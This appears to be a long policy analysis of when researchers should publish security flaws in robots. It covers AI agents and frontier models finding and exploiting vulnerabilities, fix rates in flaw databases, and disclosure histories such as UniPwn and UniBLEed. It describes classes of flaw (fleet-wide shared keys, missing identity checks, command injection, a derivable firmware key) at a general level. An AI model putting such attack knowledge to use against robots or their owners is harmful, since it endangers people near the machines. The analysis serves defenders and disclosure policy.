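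Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), who work for Snyk, ran identical scans with AI models five times in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. Of the 158 model findings that matched one from Snyk's conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one. Some of those 80 may have been false alarms, but the results suggest that two people using the same model will both find a textbook mistake and may well differ on anything subtler.

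David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested six intricate flaws in systems software, all linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They gave three other models the right file and allowed each model three attempts per flaw. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded, and four of those six concerned the same flaw, where the dangerous operation was plainly visible in one place. In the failed attempts, the models tended to settle early on a plausible but different weakness in the file. The test dates from May 2026 and limited each stage to 15 minutes, so the models available in December would probably do better. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, from October, reports that general-purpose models already find real flaws in firmware, operating system kernels and Windows drivers.

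This suggests that how easily others find a robot's flaw depends on the layer it is in. A missing identity check in a cloud service or phone app is the sort of flaw that several people will find in the same month. A timing error deep in a motor controller could stay hidden for years, as flaws in the RAND records did, though that is an inference from ordinary software.

### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

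The most direct evidence on robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), in which Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tested a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk). They gave CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, each product's name and access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. The agent looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where it could, built and tried exploits. A human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test reached the manufacturer's cloud servers.

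| Product | Findings | A serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Login details common to the whole fleet let an intruder send commands to any of 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | A missing identity check lets a stranger nearby send commands to motors that someone is wearing |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | A missing identity check could let a stranger nearby switch off the suction that holds the robot to the glass |

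Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated 30 of the 38 findings as high or critical in severity. The agent took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for experts. The researchers calculate that three agents working in parallel would have finished in about 3 hours.

The comparison with experts is the weakest part of the study. The times are approximate and do not come from a controlled experiment. An independent human team reached similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. If the 33 hours were spread evenly over the three robots, experts would have needed 11 hours for each, more than twice what that team took. At that team's pace, the agent would still have been faster, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly five.

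The count of 38 also needs qualification. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came from reading the code, and nobody confirmed them with a working exploit. One weakness in the window cleaner was inferred from a chip maker's default settings, and another appeared only once. Two more entries concern data protection law rather than security flaws in the ordinary sense. Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work, makes CAI and a defensive product for robots, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that robot makers need both.

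Even so, most of the findings are basic omissions that any competent tester would recognise. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by one of the study's co-authors, compares them with the nearly 50 flaws that he and a colleague found in robots from several manufacturers in a 2017 project. The classes of flaw were the same. He writes that the need for specialised knowledge of robots still hindered attackers slightly in 2017, but no longer did by 2026.

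The study supports part of that claim, since obscurity did not protect these three products from an agent that started with little more than their names. But specialists in robot security guided the agent, and no novices tried CAI, so the paper's statement that "anyone" with such tools can now do this work is plausible but untested. The human team took only 5 hours, so another possible reason such robots were safe earlier is that few people had bothered to look. Looking takes less work with AI, so that protection would disappear even if novices still struggled.

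### What the robot researchers chose to publish

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three manufacturers before publication. Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers decided not to request CVE identifiers for any of the 38 findings. They think the CVE system mostly gives researchers a credential and does little to get products repaired, and they doubt that it can keep pace with AI. That doubt has some support, since 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. But a hospital or company that checks its equipment against CVE lists will not find these robots.

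According to the paper, its authors are withholding specific exploitation details until patches are available. But it includes much more technical information about the individual products than an owner would need to understand the danger. A promise to wait for a patch also has no obvious end date when the manufacturer refuses all reports.

The researchers say an AI agent can recover the details in hours. If so, publishing them adds little risk, and it is hard to see why the researchers promised to withhold any. If withholding is still worthwhile, they should have withheld more.

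### How quickly the skill spreads

In April 2026, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and, unlike the April network, no deliberately planted weakness.

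Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

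An attacker would face obstacles that the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But many robots are much easier targets than Zero Energy, and few households have security staff.

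Safeguards matter less once similar skill reaches open-weight models, because people can run these on their own computers without a provider monitoring them. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that this takes six to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and a shorter one since, though it cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps. GPT-6 Astra was already available for testing in September 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put comparable open-weight models in March or April 2027. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI also expects that such models may appear in 2027.

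A robot stays in use for far longer than that. If a researcher withholds a flaw today because only the best closed models could find it, she should expect freely available models to be able to find it too before most owners have replaced their robots.

### What hardware still demands

An AI agent can test copies of a web program thousands of times an hour, but to test a robot, somebody has to buy it, find space for it, charge it, reset it when it falls over and perhaps open it to read its memory. These requirements slow down human and AI attackers alike, and better AI models remove few of them.

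*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives a rough indication of how well the skill transfers. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any challenge in the top category. The scores combine software and hardware, so they don't show how much harder the hardware was.

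For many robots, needing the hardware is less of an obstacle to attackers than it appears. Anyone can download a robot's phone app and study it without owning the robot, and the study of the three consumer robots found important weaknesses in the apps and cloud services. The price of a robot also matters little when the same flaw affects the whole fleet, as it did with the lawnmower.

An attacker who finds a flaw must also be able to reach a victim. Using the exoskeleton's wireless flaw requires being near the person wearing it, and attacking a robot in a guarded refinery requires getting within range. Publishing the technical detail removes neither obstacle. Such attacks may be rare because they are local and risky for the attacker, which would remain true even if everyone knew the method.

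### What a withheld exploit is still worth

Tarreau and the co-author writing for IOActive conclude from this evidence that secrecy has largely stopped working, so delay mainly keeps owners uninformed. Others, including the kernel's security team, accept that a flaw's existence will not stay secret but still withhold the finished attack method. The evidence better supports the second position, at least for flaws that have no fix yet.

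The October 2026 flaw in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications, shows how a leak can let many more people exploit a flaw that capable teams have already found. Two members of an OpenAI-led defence consortium had found it independently before the public heard of it. PHP's developers announced the flaw 18 hours before the patch, without the technical details. Then someone accidentally released a video demonstrating it, and other people, with the help of AI, worked out how to exploit it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes at least one widely shared proof of concept that made the attack simple, so anyone who saw it could exploit the flaw.

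The second assumption behind the table therefore matters a great deal. Suppose attackers find the robot flaw after an average of one month, but carry out only a tenth as many attacks as would follow publication. Silence then prevents about 90% of the attacks over five years instead of 2%. If they carry out half as many, silence prevents about half. The number of people who would use a flaw matters more than how soon the first of them finds it, but the rediscovery studies measure only the timing.

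AI will probably raise that fraction, because it reduces the work for everyone. Guo and colleagues judge the risk from AI by what it adds to attacks people can already carry out, and a published exploit can be judged the same way. In the RAND records, which end in 2016, the median time to build an exploit for a known flaw was 22 days, so a finished one saved an attacker weeks. It may save an attacker with a good AI agent only an afternoon. It saves much more for someone who has no agent, cannot get past a model's safeguards or would give up at the first failed step. These people are at the lower end of what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, and researchers have not yet counted how many of them would attack a robot.

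The inspection robot's missing identity check is as simple as those CAI found, so the researcher should assume that others will discover it within months, perhaps weeks. Keeping the flaw's existence quiet would therefore gain little, which is a reason to warn owners early. Leaving out the exact commands would still keep them from people who would only copy and paste, though it won't stop a determined attacker.

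## Who can act on a disclosed robot flaw, and how often is it fixed?

An early warning helps the inspection robot's owners only if someone can then protect the machines. For some flaws, one engineer at the manufacturer can protect the whole fleet in an afternoon. Other flaws require every owner to act, and a few will remain until someone replaces a part or the whole robot.

### Repairs that need nothing from the owner

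The fastest remedy is a change in the manufacturer's cloud. Where remote commands pass through the company's servers, a new check there protects every robot at once, including those whose owners don't know about the flaw. SharkNinja fixed its Shark robot vacuums this way in July 2026, and Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service the same month, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). But a cloud change does not stop an attacker who contacts the robot directly by radio, and Unitree later released new firmware.

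An automatic update is slower. The manufacturer has to write and test new software, and the update reaches only robots that are switched on and online. It suits a vacuum cleaner better than a factory arm, which operators don't want to restart during a shift. The update channel must also be secure. According to IOActive, the window cleaner in the 2026 study of three consumer robots accepted new firmware without checking that it came from the maker, so attackers could use the same channel. One round of updates may not be enough. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that some security concerns remained when DJI released updates for its robot vacuums in 2026.

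### An update that customers must install

In many factories, the manufacturer can offer a fix but the customer has to install it. On 11 May 2026 the Danish company Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people, published an advisory for CVE-2026-8153, a command injection flaw in which the software passes an outsider's input to the operating system as a command. Anyone who can reach the affected service over the network can take control of the arm's controller without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

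Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, and she and Universal Robots coordinated its disclosure through CISA and CERT/CC. By the time the advisory came out, the company had posted a fixed version of its PolyScope software, 5.25.1, on its support site. Each customer then had to learn of the update, download it, choose a time to stop the arm, and install it.

Scheduling an update can be the slow part of fixing a flaw. HeadTopics' *止められないロボットをどう守るのか？*, a Japanese news summary about protecting robots that cannot be stopped, describes factories that run continuously and plan stoppages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the user test an update before installation. Attackers may need less time than that. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recently measured only eight days between the publication of a flaw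 and its exploitation. That figure covers software in general, and robot arms may attract attackers more slowly.

The first public notice also contained an error. The CVE record of 8 May, as held in MITRE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), advised users to update to version 5.21.1 or later. NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeated the number. But every version before 5.25.1 was vulnerable, as the corrected record of 11 May in the database GCVE (2026) shows. A factory already running version 5.22, with only the notice to rely on, could have concluded that weekend that it didn't need to update, and so remained vulnerable.

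CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) followed on 14 May and gave the correct version. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026) confirms the date. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, and on 30 October the threat-tracking service OffSeq still listed no exploit in the main public collections and no reported attack. Nearly six months without a known attack is encouraging, especially because CISA had judged that attackers could automate the exploit. But it is weak evidence of safety, because a factory may not notice or report an intrusion into a robot controller. It also doesn't show how many customers have installed the update.

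### Isolation and new hardware

Owners who cannot update can try to keep attackers away from the robot. This may be the quickest protection for a single alert owner, since it doesn't depend on the manufacturer. Across a fleet it tends to be slow and patchy, because every owner has to understand the problem and find the right setting. Universal Robots advises customers to put the arm behind a firewall, separate it from the business network, and switch off the affected service or, if they need it, limit it to trusted computers. The advisory explains these steps without operational detail.

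A robot isolated from the network may lose remote monitoring or its connection to the system that assigns it work. For a robot such as Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, whose recently published flaws had no reported solution in early December 2026, the alternative to isolation may be to stop using it.

An owner also has to know how the robot is connected, which water utilities in the United States have had trouble with. More than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, and the attackers did not need a conventional software flaw. Controllers like these often go online through mobile modems that contractors install, sometimes without proper documentation. An integrator who adds a modem to a robot for remote support could create the same problem, and an owner who isolates the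 factory network would miss the modem.

Replacing hardware is the slowest way to fix a flaw. In May 2026 the security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the boot code of Qualcomm chips that affects industrial equipment, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). Boot code is the first code a chip runs when it starts, and the chip maker writes it permanently into the chip during manufacture, so no update can change it. The chip maker has to produce a corrected part, the robot maker has to test it in the robot, and someone has to pay for the exchange. Factory control equipment usually lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes over 20, according to HeadTopics. Unless the manufacturer recalls the robots, many owners will probably keep the flawed chip until they replace the robot for other reasons.

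### How many recorded flaws have a fix?

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The first analysis of the database is the broadest recent count of such flaws. It assessed 1,134 records using data up to 16 November, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. An attacker could use 897 of the flaws over a network or from nearby, while eight required touching the hardware.

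The database has 255 records specific to robots, and 127 of them (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user, so isolating the robot from the network would often help. The group judged that 81 of the flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks. If confirmed fixes are as common among those 81 as among the others, about 41 of them lack one.

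Other counts show how much a fix rate depends on what goes into it.

| Flaws counted | Share with a fix |
|---|---|
| AI software in the Robotic Hacking Community's database | 90% |
| US water equipment, from TechRadar's report of a count by the security firm Securin | 58% |
| Robots in the Robotic Hacking Community's database | 49.8% |
| Flaws that Anthropic's AI-assisted searches reported to software projects, from invidis | About 12% |

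The bottom row has the lowest fix rate, even though these flaws are in ordinary software, which is usually easier to repair than a robot. By early November, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws, and projects had fixed only about 600. The company says human review is the bottleneck. A database with many new reports will therefore show a lower fix rate than one full of old, settled cases, whatever the product.

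The 255 records also do not represent robots in general. A flaw enters the database only after someone has found and published it. Researchers tend to test robots they can afford or borrow, and a model that sold a million units counts the same as a laboratory machine. The database may also omit some well-documented flaws. If it was built from CVE records, for instance, it would not contain the 38 findings from the three consumer robots, which have no CVE identifiers. If makers that ignore researchers are underrepresented for this reason, the true fix rate is lower than 49.8%.

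However, the figure may understate how often robot flaws are fixed, because it counts only confirmed fixes and a robot maker can repair its cloud without telling anyone. A fix to open-source AI software is much easier to confirm because the changed code is public. Some of the gap between robots and AI software may therefore reflect how visible the repairs are, but probably not all of it. For robots to reach 90%, 103 of the 128 records without a confirmed fix, or about four in five, would need to have been fixed unseen.

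Robots in use can remain vulnerable after a flaw is confirmed as fixed. The Universal Robots flaw counts as fixed from May 2026, even in a factory that has never installed the update. The 49.8% is best read as a rough measure of how often owners have an update to install or a repair they can rely on. The share of robots that are protected could be well below that.

The database also has a commercial connection. VicOne, a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, helped to build it, and CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* says researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory organise the group's hacking village. VicOne sells risk assessments for robots before deployment and monitoring afterwards, according to its announcement of a partnership with California Robotics. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* reports that the company was due to show such products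 at a trade fair in Osaka that opened on the day the database launched. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also invites reports of robot flaws and describes a scope within which the company can assign CVE identifiers.

A company that sells protection for robots benefits when robots appear dangerous and poorly maintained. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, because the database is open and outsiders can check the records. The commercial interest matters most where the count depends on judgement, as in rating 81 flaws dangerous and deciding what counts as evidence of a fix.

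### How manufacturers have responded since 2017

Robot makers have had warnings about security flaws for nearly a decade. IOActive (2017) announced on 1 March that it had found nearly 50 flaws in products from SoftBank Robotics, UBTECH Robotics, ROBOTIS, Universal Robots, Rethink Robotics and Asratec. Its researchers had spent six months testing phone apps, robot operating systems and firmware. They told all six companies many weeks before naming them publicly, and withheld the technical details until the companies had had adequate time to respond.

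The warning alone led to few repairs. In 2026, IOActive reported that four of the six companies had replied. Two said they would fix the flaws but never did, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. This is the researchers' own account of only six companies, but it shows that manufacturers do not always use the extra time they get when researchers withhold detail.

Some manufacturers did not accept that repairs were their job. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post about a reporting programme run by the robot security company Alias Robotics, recounts conversations at a robotics conference in 2018. One manufacturer knew about reported flaws and left them to the end user. Another said it had no need to pay for flaw reports because it had no flaws. Alias had a service to sell, and nobody can check these anonymous remarks.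 Its later survey, reported in *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, suggests that many people in robotics disagreed with those manufacturers. Among European respondents, 86% held robot vendors and integrators responsible for damage from a cyber incident, and 14% held the end user responsible.

In 2019 Alias tried to pressure manufacturers by launching the Robot Vulnerability Database, a public list that anyone could read and contribute to. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that a search for "robot" in the CVE list returned only 43 entries, many with too little detail for an integrator to tell whether a particular machine was affected. The new database recorded both an ordinary severity score and a robot-specific one that accounts for physical safety.

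Alias Robotics' policy was to publish a flaw 90 days after first contacting the manufacturer, or sooner if a fix came out. The company's paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* acknowledges copying the policy from Google and argues that pressure for quicker fixes gives attackers less time. The policy bound only the company's own engineers. Alias Robotics told other robot developers that it hoped they would follow the policy but could not enforce it, so the database could also receive flaws that the manufacturer did not know about.

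Mayoral Vilches and colleagues wanted entries to include more detail, such as an exploit to confirm the flaw and a ready-made software environment for reproducing it. They argued that engineers must reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, which takes a long time because each robot combines so many parts. They are right that this would help engineers, but making the package public would also save attackers the set-up work.

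The database's early counts reflected where people had looked more than which robots were safest. ABB, the Swiss-Swedish maker of industrial robots, had 61 of the 102 entries in the researchers' table, while Universal Robots had five. Alias Robotics now advertises more than 80 flaws found in Universal Robots' arms and more than 100 in the mobile robots of Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which hospitals and factories use. The number for Universal Robots rose because Alias had examined several models and firmware versions in depth.

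Alias also published figures on how long repairs took.

| Manufacturer | Repair times reported by Alias Robotics |
|---|---|
| ABB | 14 days at the fastest; more than four years (about 1,500 days) on average |
| Universal Robots | Some flaws still without a fix after more than a year |
| MiR | Some flaws still without a fix after more than a year |

If the 1,500 days run from the first report to ABB, a 90-day deadline, borrowed from web browsers, would expire about 1,400 days before the average fix. Its expiry alone would not speed up the repair. For the illustrative fleet of 10,000 robots, that gap would add 14 million device-days of exposure, compared with 18 million over five years with no fix at all.

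The ABB average can mislead, however, because a few very old flaws can raise it substantially. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues also noted that several ABB entries concerned general factory technology and needed closer examination. They found an entry whose supposed mitigation warned users about the risk without changing the product. Counting such a warning as a repair would make the repair record look better than it was.

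Some firms have since become easier to deal with. Universal Robots was one of the six companies in IOActive's 2017 report, and Alias later criticised it for leaving flaws unfixed. In 2026 it had a coordinated disclosure policy, and it released a fix with its advisory and thanked the person who had reported the flaw. Boston Dynamics accepts reports by email and promises to investigate them, but pays no rewards. In *REP 2006*, Open Robotics promises not to take legal action against people who research ROS software in good faith and follow its rules. Hypershell, by contrast, still refuses reports.

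A researcher who delays publication has more reason to expect a fix if the manufacturer has an address for security reports. A private report to Universal Robots, for example, led to an update that customers could install. If a company refuses reports, an embargo gives nobody time to prepare a fix unless a coordinator can persuade the company or reach its suppliers.

### Vulnerable models that no advisory names

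Owners can act on an advisory only if it names their product. Products often share firmware code, so an exploit written for one model may work on another that nobody tested. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (2026), a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, measured how often advisories for routers and cameras leave out vulnerable models. Its researchers collected 54 exploit scripts from 2010 to 2025 and ran them automatically against 3,569 firmware images from 566 devices.

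The researchers found 467 combinations of a device and an exploit that worked on it. Of these, 422, or about nine in ten, were missing from disclosures. The missing combinations covered 290 models still in circulation, 181 of which were vulnerable even with their latest firmware. An internet scan found more than 1.04 million active devices among those 181 models.

The scan counted devices of the affected models that were reachable online. It did not show that an attacker could break into each one, which may also depend on the device's settings. But the researchers call their estimate of the overlooked risk a lower bound, and 54 scripts are a small sample of the exploits published over 15 years.

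Newer firmware stopped the exploits on the other 109 models, so their owners could have protected themselves by updating, but no advisory had told them that their model was affected. Owners of the 181 could not protect themselves by updating. For both groups, this was about the worst result disclosure can produce, because attackers had a working public exploit and the advisory had not warned owners.

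This finding only partly supports withholding exploits, because the makers of the unnamed models could have used the same scripts to test their products. An advisory that never mentions the shared code also leaves those makers unaware of the problem. It is better to trace the flawed component and privately send the test to every company known to use it before publishing anything that works as an attack. If the supplier will not identify its customers, naming the component in the advisory at least gives other makers a reason to check.

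Robots also share parts. Alias Robotics' *Issues*, the public list of entries in its database, links one weakness in operating-system settings to several MiR models and to the separate ER series. In another case, from 2020, weak default login details let an attacker take control of MiR robots remotely. According to the GCVE record, Alias confirmed the flaw in two models, and the manufacturer said it might also apply to three more. Owners of those three models would have had to decide whether to isolate their robots without confirmation that they were affected.

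But the figure of 1.04 million cannot be applied to robots, because the researchers tested no robot firmware. Routers are built to face the internet, and many cameras have remote management pages that anyone can find with a scan. Universal Robots says its arms are not designed for direct access from the internet and that a company firewall typically blocks such access. A robot may therefore be harder to reach than a camera with the same flaw, unless the robot's maker connects it through a vulnerable cloud service.

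Attackers also want devices for different reasons. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found that routers and cameras drew more than 93% of the attacks aimed at specific connected devices among its customers between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic, made up 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs. Its operators need large numbers of devices that are always online, so a few hundred hospital robots are of little use to them. Someone who wants to disrupt a particular hospital would have more reason to attack its robots.

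Two other Zscaler findings are more relevant to robots. Attackers still tried to exploit flaws more than ten years old, including some in a development kit from the chip maker Realtek, so an old flaw may still matter late in a robot's working life. Attacks on one brand of internet phone also began soon after a public demonstration appeared. A demonstration on one robot could put others with the same part at similar risk.

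## What happened when flaws in robots were published?

Researchers deciding what to publish can learn from what followed earlier disclosures. The table compares nine cases by six facts. UniPwn and UniBLEed are researchers' names for two attacks on Unitree's walking robots. Both work through Bluetooth, the short-range radio link owners use to set up a new robot. "Known misuse" means publicly recorded attacks by anyone other than the researchers.

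| Case | First report | Maker's reply | Fix | Publication | Detail published | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (Unitree) | 14 May 2025 | Talks, then silence | Promised on 29 September; one flaw still open on 7 October | 20 September 2025 | Proof of concept and shared keys | None |
| Two Go2 flaws (Unitree) | 29 October 2025 | Within a day | Update on 24 February; one flaw likely to stay in education models | 27 February 2026 | Long technical account | None |
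| Firmware key (Unitree) | Never | Not asked | None at publication | 26 February 2026 | Key material and a working tool | None |
| UniBLEed (Unitree) | May 2026 | Prompt, with a reward | Cloud by 6 August; firmware reportedly 1 September | 27 August 2026 | Long technical account | None |
| Shark vacuums | 1 March 2026 | Acknowledged, then missed its own date | 20 July | 13 July 2026 | Method, but no exploit code | None |
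| DJI Romo vacuums | By early February 2026 | Disputed, then a reward | Early February | February 2026 | Cause and consequence | None |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Not public | Not public | None reported by 4 December | By early December 2026 | Advisory | None |
| Hellohas robots | Not public | Says it told all users | All units, according to the maker | 31 July 2026 | Advisory | None |
| Ecovacs vacuums | Not established | Blamed reused passwords | In stages | December 2023 and August 2024 | Conference talks | Intrusions in May 2024 |

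### UniPwn

In 2025 security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The attack exploited encryption keys shared by every unit, a very weak identity check and a command injection flaw. A captured robot could then find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without human help. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called the attack the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. All four models were vulnerable because their firmware derives from the same code, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

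The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a hacker group that assigns CVE identifiers. Unitree took two weeks to set up an email address for security reports, according to BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots*. In June and July the researchers also pressed the company about its use of openly licensed code from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which mixed a licensing dispute with the security report. On 20 July Unitree indicated that a fix might take years.

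That same month Makris posted the shared keys on the social network X. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying in July, while BeyondMachines says contact ended in early September. If July is right, the posting may have helped end the talks, or Makris may have posted the keys because the talks had already failed.

On 20 September, 129 days after first contact, the researchers published everything. Their proof of concept only restarted the robot, but Makris said an attacker could also install hidden software that steals data and blocks later updates. He said he published partly because of past bad experience with Unitree. He had earlier reported what he considered a backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog. In a reply that TechBullion reproduces, Unitree said that it had never hidden this remote-access service and that the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers.

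Makris also tried to privately warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He told IEEE Spectrum that he would have explained the flaw to them before going public, but they ignored him. A private warning to the people most at risk may be a good alternative to publication, but it depends on a busy organisation recognising that a message from a stranger is worth reading.

On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. In July the company had given a timescale of quarters or years. Either the work was easier than it had claimed, or the September statement was optimistic. AHA! gave some support to the second explanation when it confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not address the command injection flaw described in its notice. Unitree may still have repaired other parts of the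 chain by then.

The CVE identifiers came out on 26 September, six days after the exploit, so owners who relied on CVE lists would have learned of the danger late. CISA's assessment of 30 September, in the GCVE record, lists a proof of concept but no attacks. It also classes the flaw as one that attackers cannot automate, although the researchers described robots infecting one another. The difference may be because an attacker must first get within Bluetooth range of one robot.

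Owners could partly protect themselves without the exploit. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised them to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks, but said an owner has to hack the robot "to secure it for real". This is the best argument for having published the operational detail. When a manufacturer locks owners out of their robots and does not fix the flaws, owners may be able to fix them only by using an exploit. But few owners have the skill to do this, and the same detail was available to everyone else, including attackers.

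Mayoral-Vilches had also found that Unitree robots streamed data, possibly including sound, images and maps of their surroundings, to servers in China without their owners being notified. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security assessment of the G1, argues that humanoids create immediate security problems even though the market for them is still years from maturity. Unitree disputed the account of its data collection. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*, the company said its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region.

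Disclosing that a robot sends data to its manufacturer carries much less risk than disclosing UniPwn. An outside attacker gains little from the information, whereas an owner can disconnect the robot the same day. An embargo would also have delayed the news for the benefit of the company whose conduct was in question.

### Two decisions in February 2026

Olivier Laflamme and fellow researcher Ruikai received a Unitree Go2 robot on 24 October 2025 and found a serious flaw two days later. It let someone on the same network run programs with full control of the robot. Laflamme (2026) writes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that they wrote to Unitree on 29 October and got an answer the next day. Unitree asked them to repeat the attack on newer firmware, where it failed. That same day, the researchers found another way in, through the data that Unitree's phone app stores.

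These researchers used the published UniPwn exploit to get into their own robot and study it. The exploit thus contributed indirectly to the discovery of two more flaws, at least one of which Unitree later patched. Estimates of an exploit's value to defenders usually leave out this use, although attackers can study a robot in the same way.

A leak nearly broke the embargo. On 6 November a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the report on X, apparently without realising that it was confidential. Laflamme had given the link only to Unitree. The researcher removed the post, and the correspondence moved from email to a messaging service. Laflamme believes the posting was an honest mistake, and he does not connect it in his chronology with China's rules on reporting flaws. Coordinated disclosure requires sending the manufacturer the full attack steps, and their secrecy then depends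 on how the manufacturer handles them.

Unitree reproduced both attacks by 18 November and opened a public reporting programme the next day. On 30 December the researchers gave 60 days' notice of publication. Laflamme's entry for that day describes the same flaw as both repaired and still in progress, so the fix date is slightly unclear. According to his later entry, Unitree released an update, version 1.1.13, on 24 February to address the flaw involving the phone app, and the write-up followed three days later. The flaw the researchers found first will probably remain in the education models. Laflamme attributes this to the nature of the product. Its buyers presumably want open access so that they can program the robot.

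Makris made the opposite decision that week. He had found that anyone could work out the key protecting Unitree's firmware updates and use it to produce altered firmware that a robot would accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect the company's whole current range. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Makris released a working tool on 26 February, the same day as the notice of the flaw.

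Makris had good reason to distrust Unitree after the summer of 2025. But when he first approached AHA! on 30 December, Unitree had opened its reporting programme nearly six weeks earlier and had been working with Laflamme for two months. Makris could have sent the company a single email to test whether its attitude had changed, and he would have lost a few weeks at most if it had ignored him.

His decision did less immediate damage than it might have because no publicly documented method existed at the time for slipping altered firmware into a robot's update process without the owner's knowledge. The tool is also useful to owners who want to inspect or modify their machines. But it becomes much more dangerous once someone finds a way to install altered firmware secretly, and nobody can withdraw it then.

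*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated command execution on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi settings. UniPwn had used the same class of flaw in the same function eight months earlier. The demonstration alone does not show whether Unitree's repair had failed or had never reached that robot.

### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on Unitree's G1 humanoid and found two ways to take full control of the computer that moves it. One needed a connection to the robot's network, and the other started over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth route depended partly on a mistake in Unitree's cloud, which would give any registered user the secret key of someone else's robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable the collision detection of a robot weighing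 about 90 pounds (41 kg).

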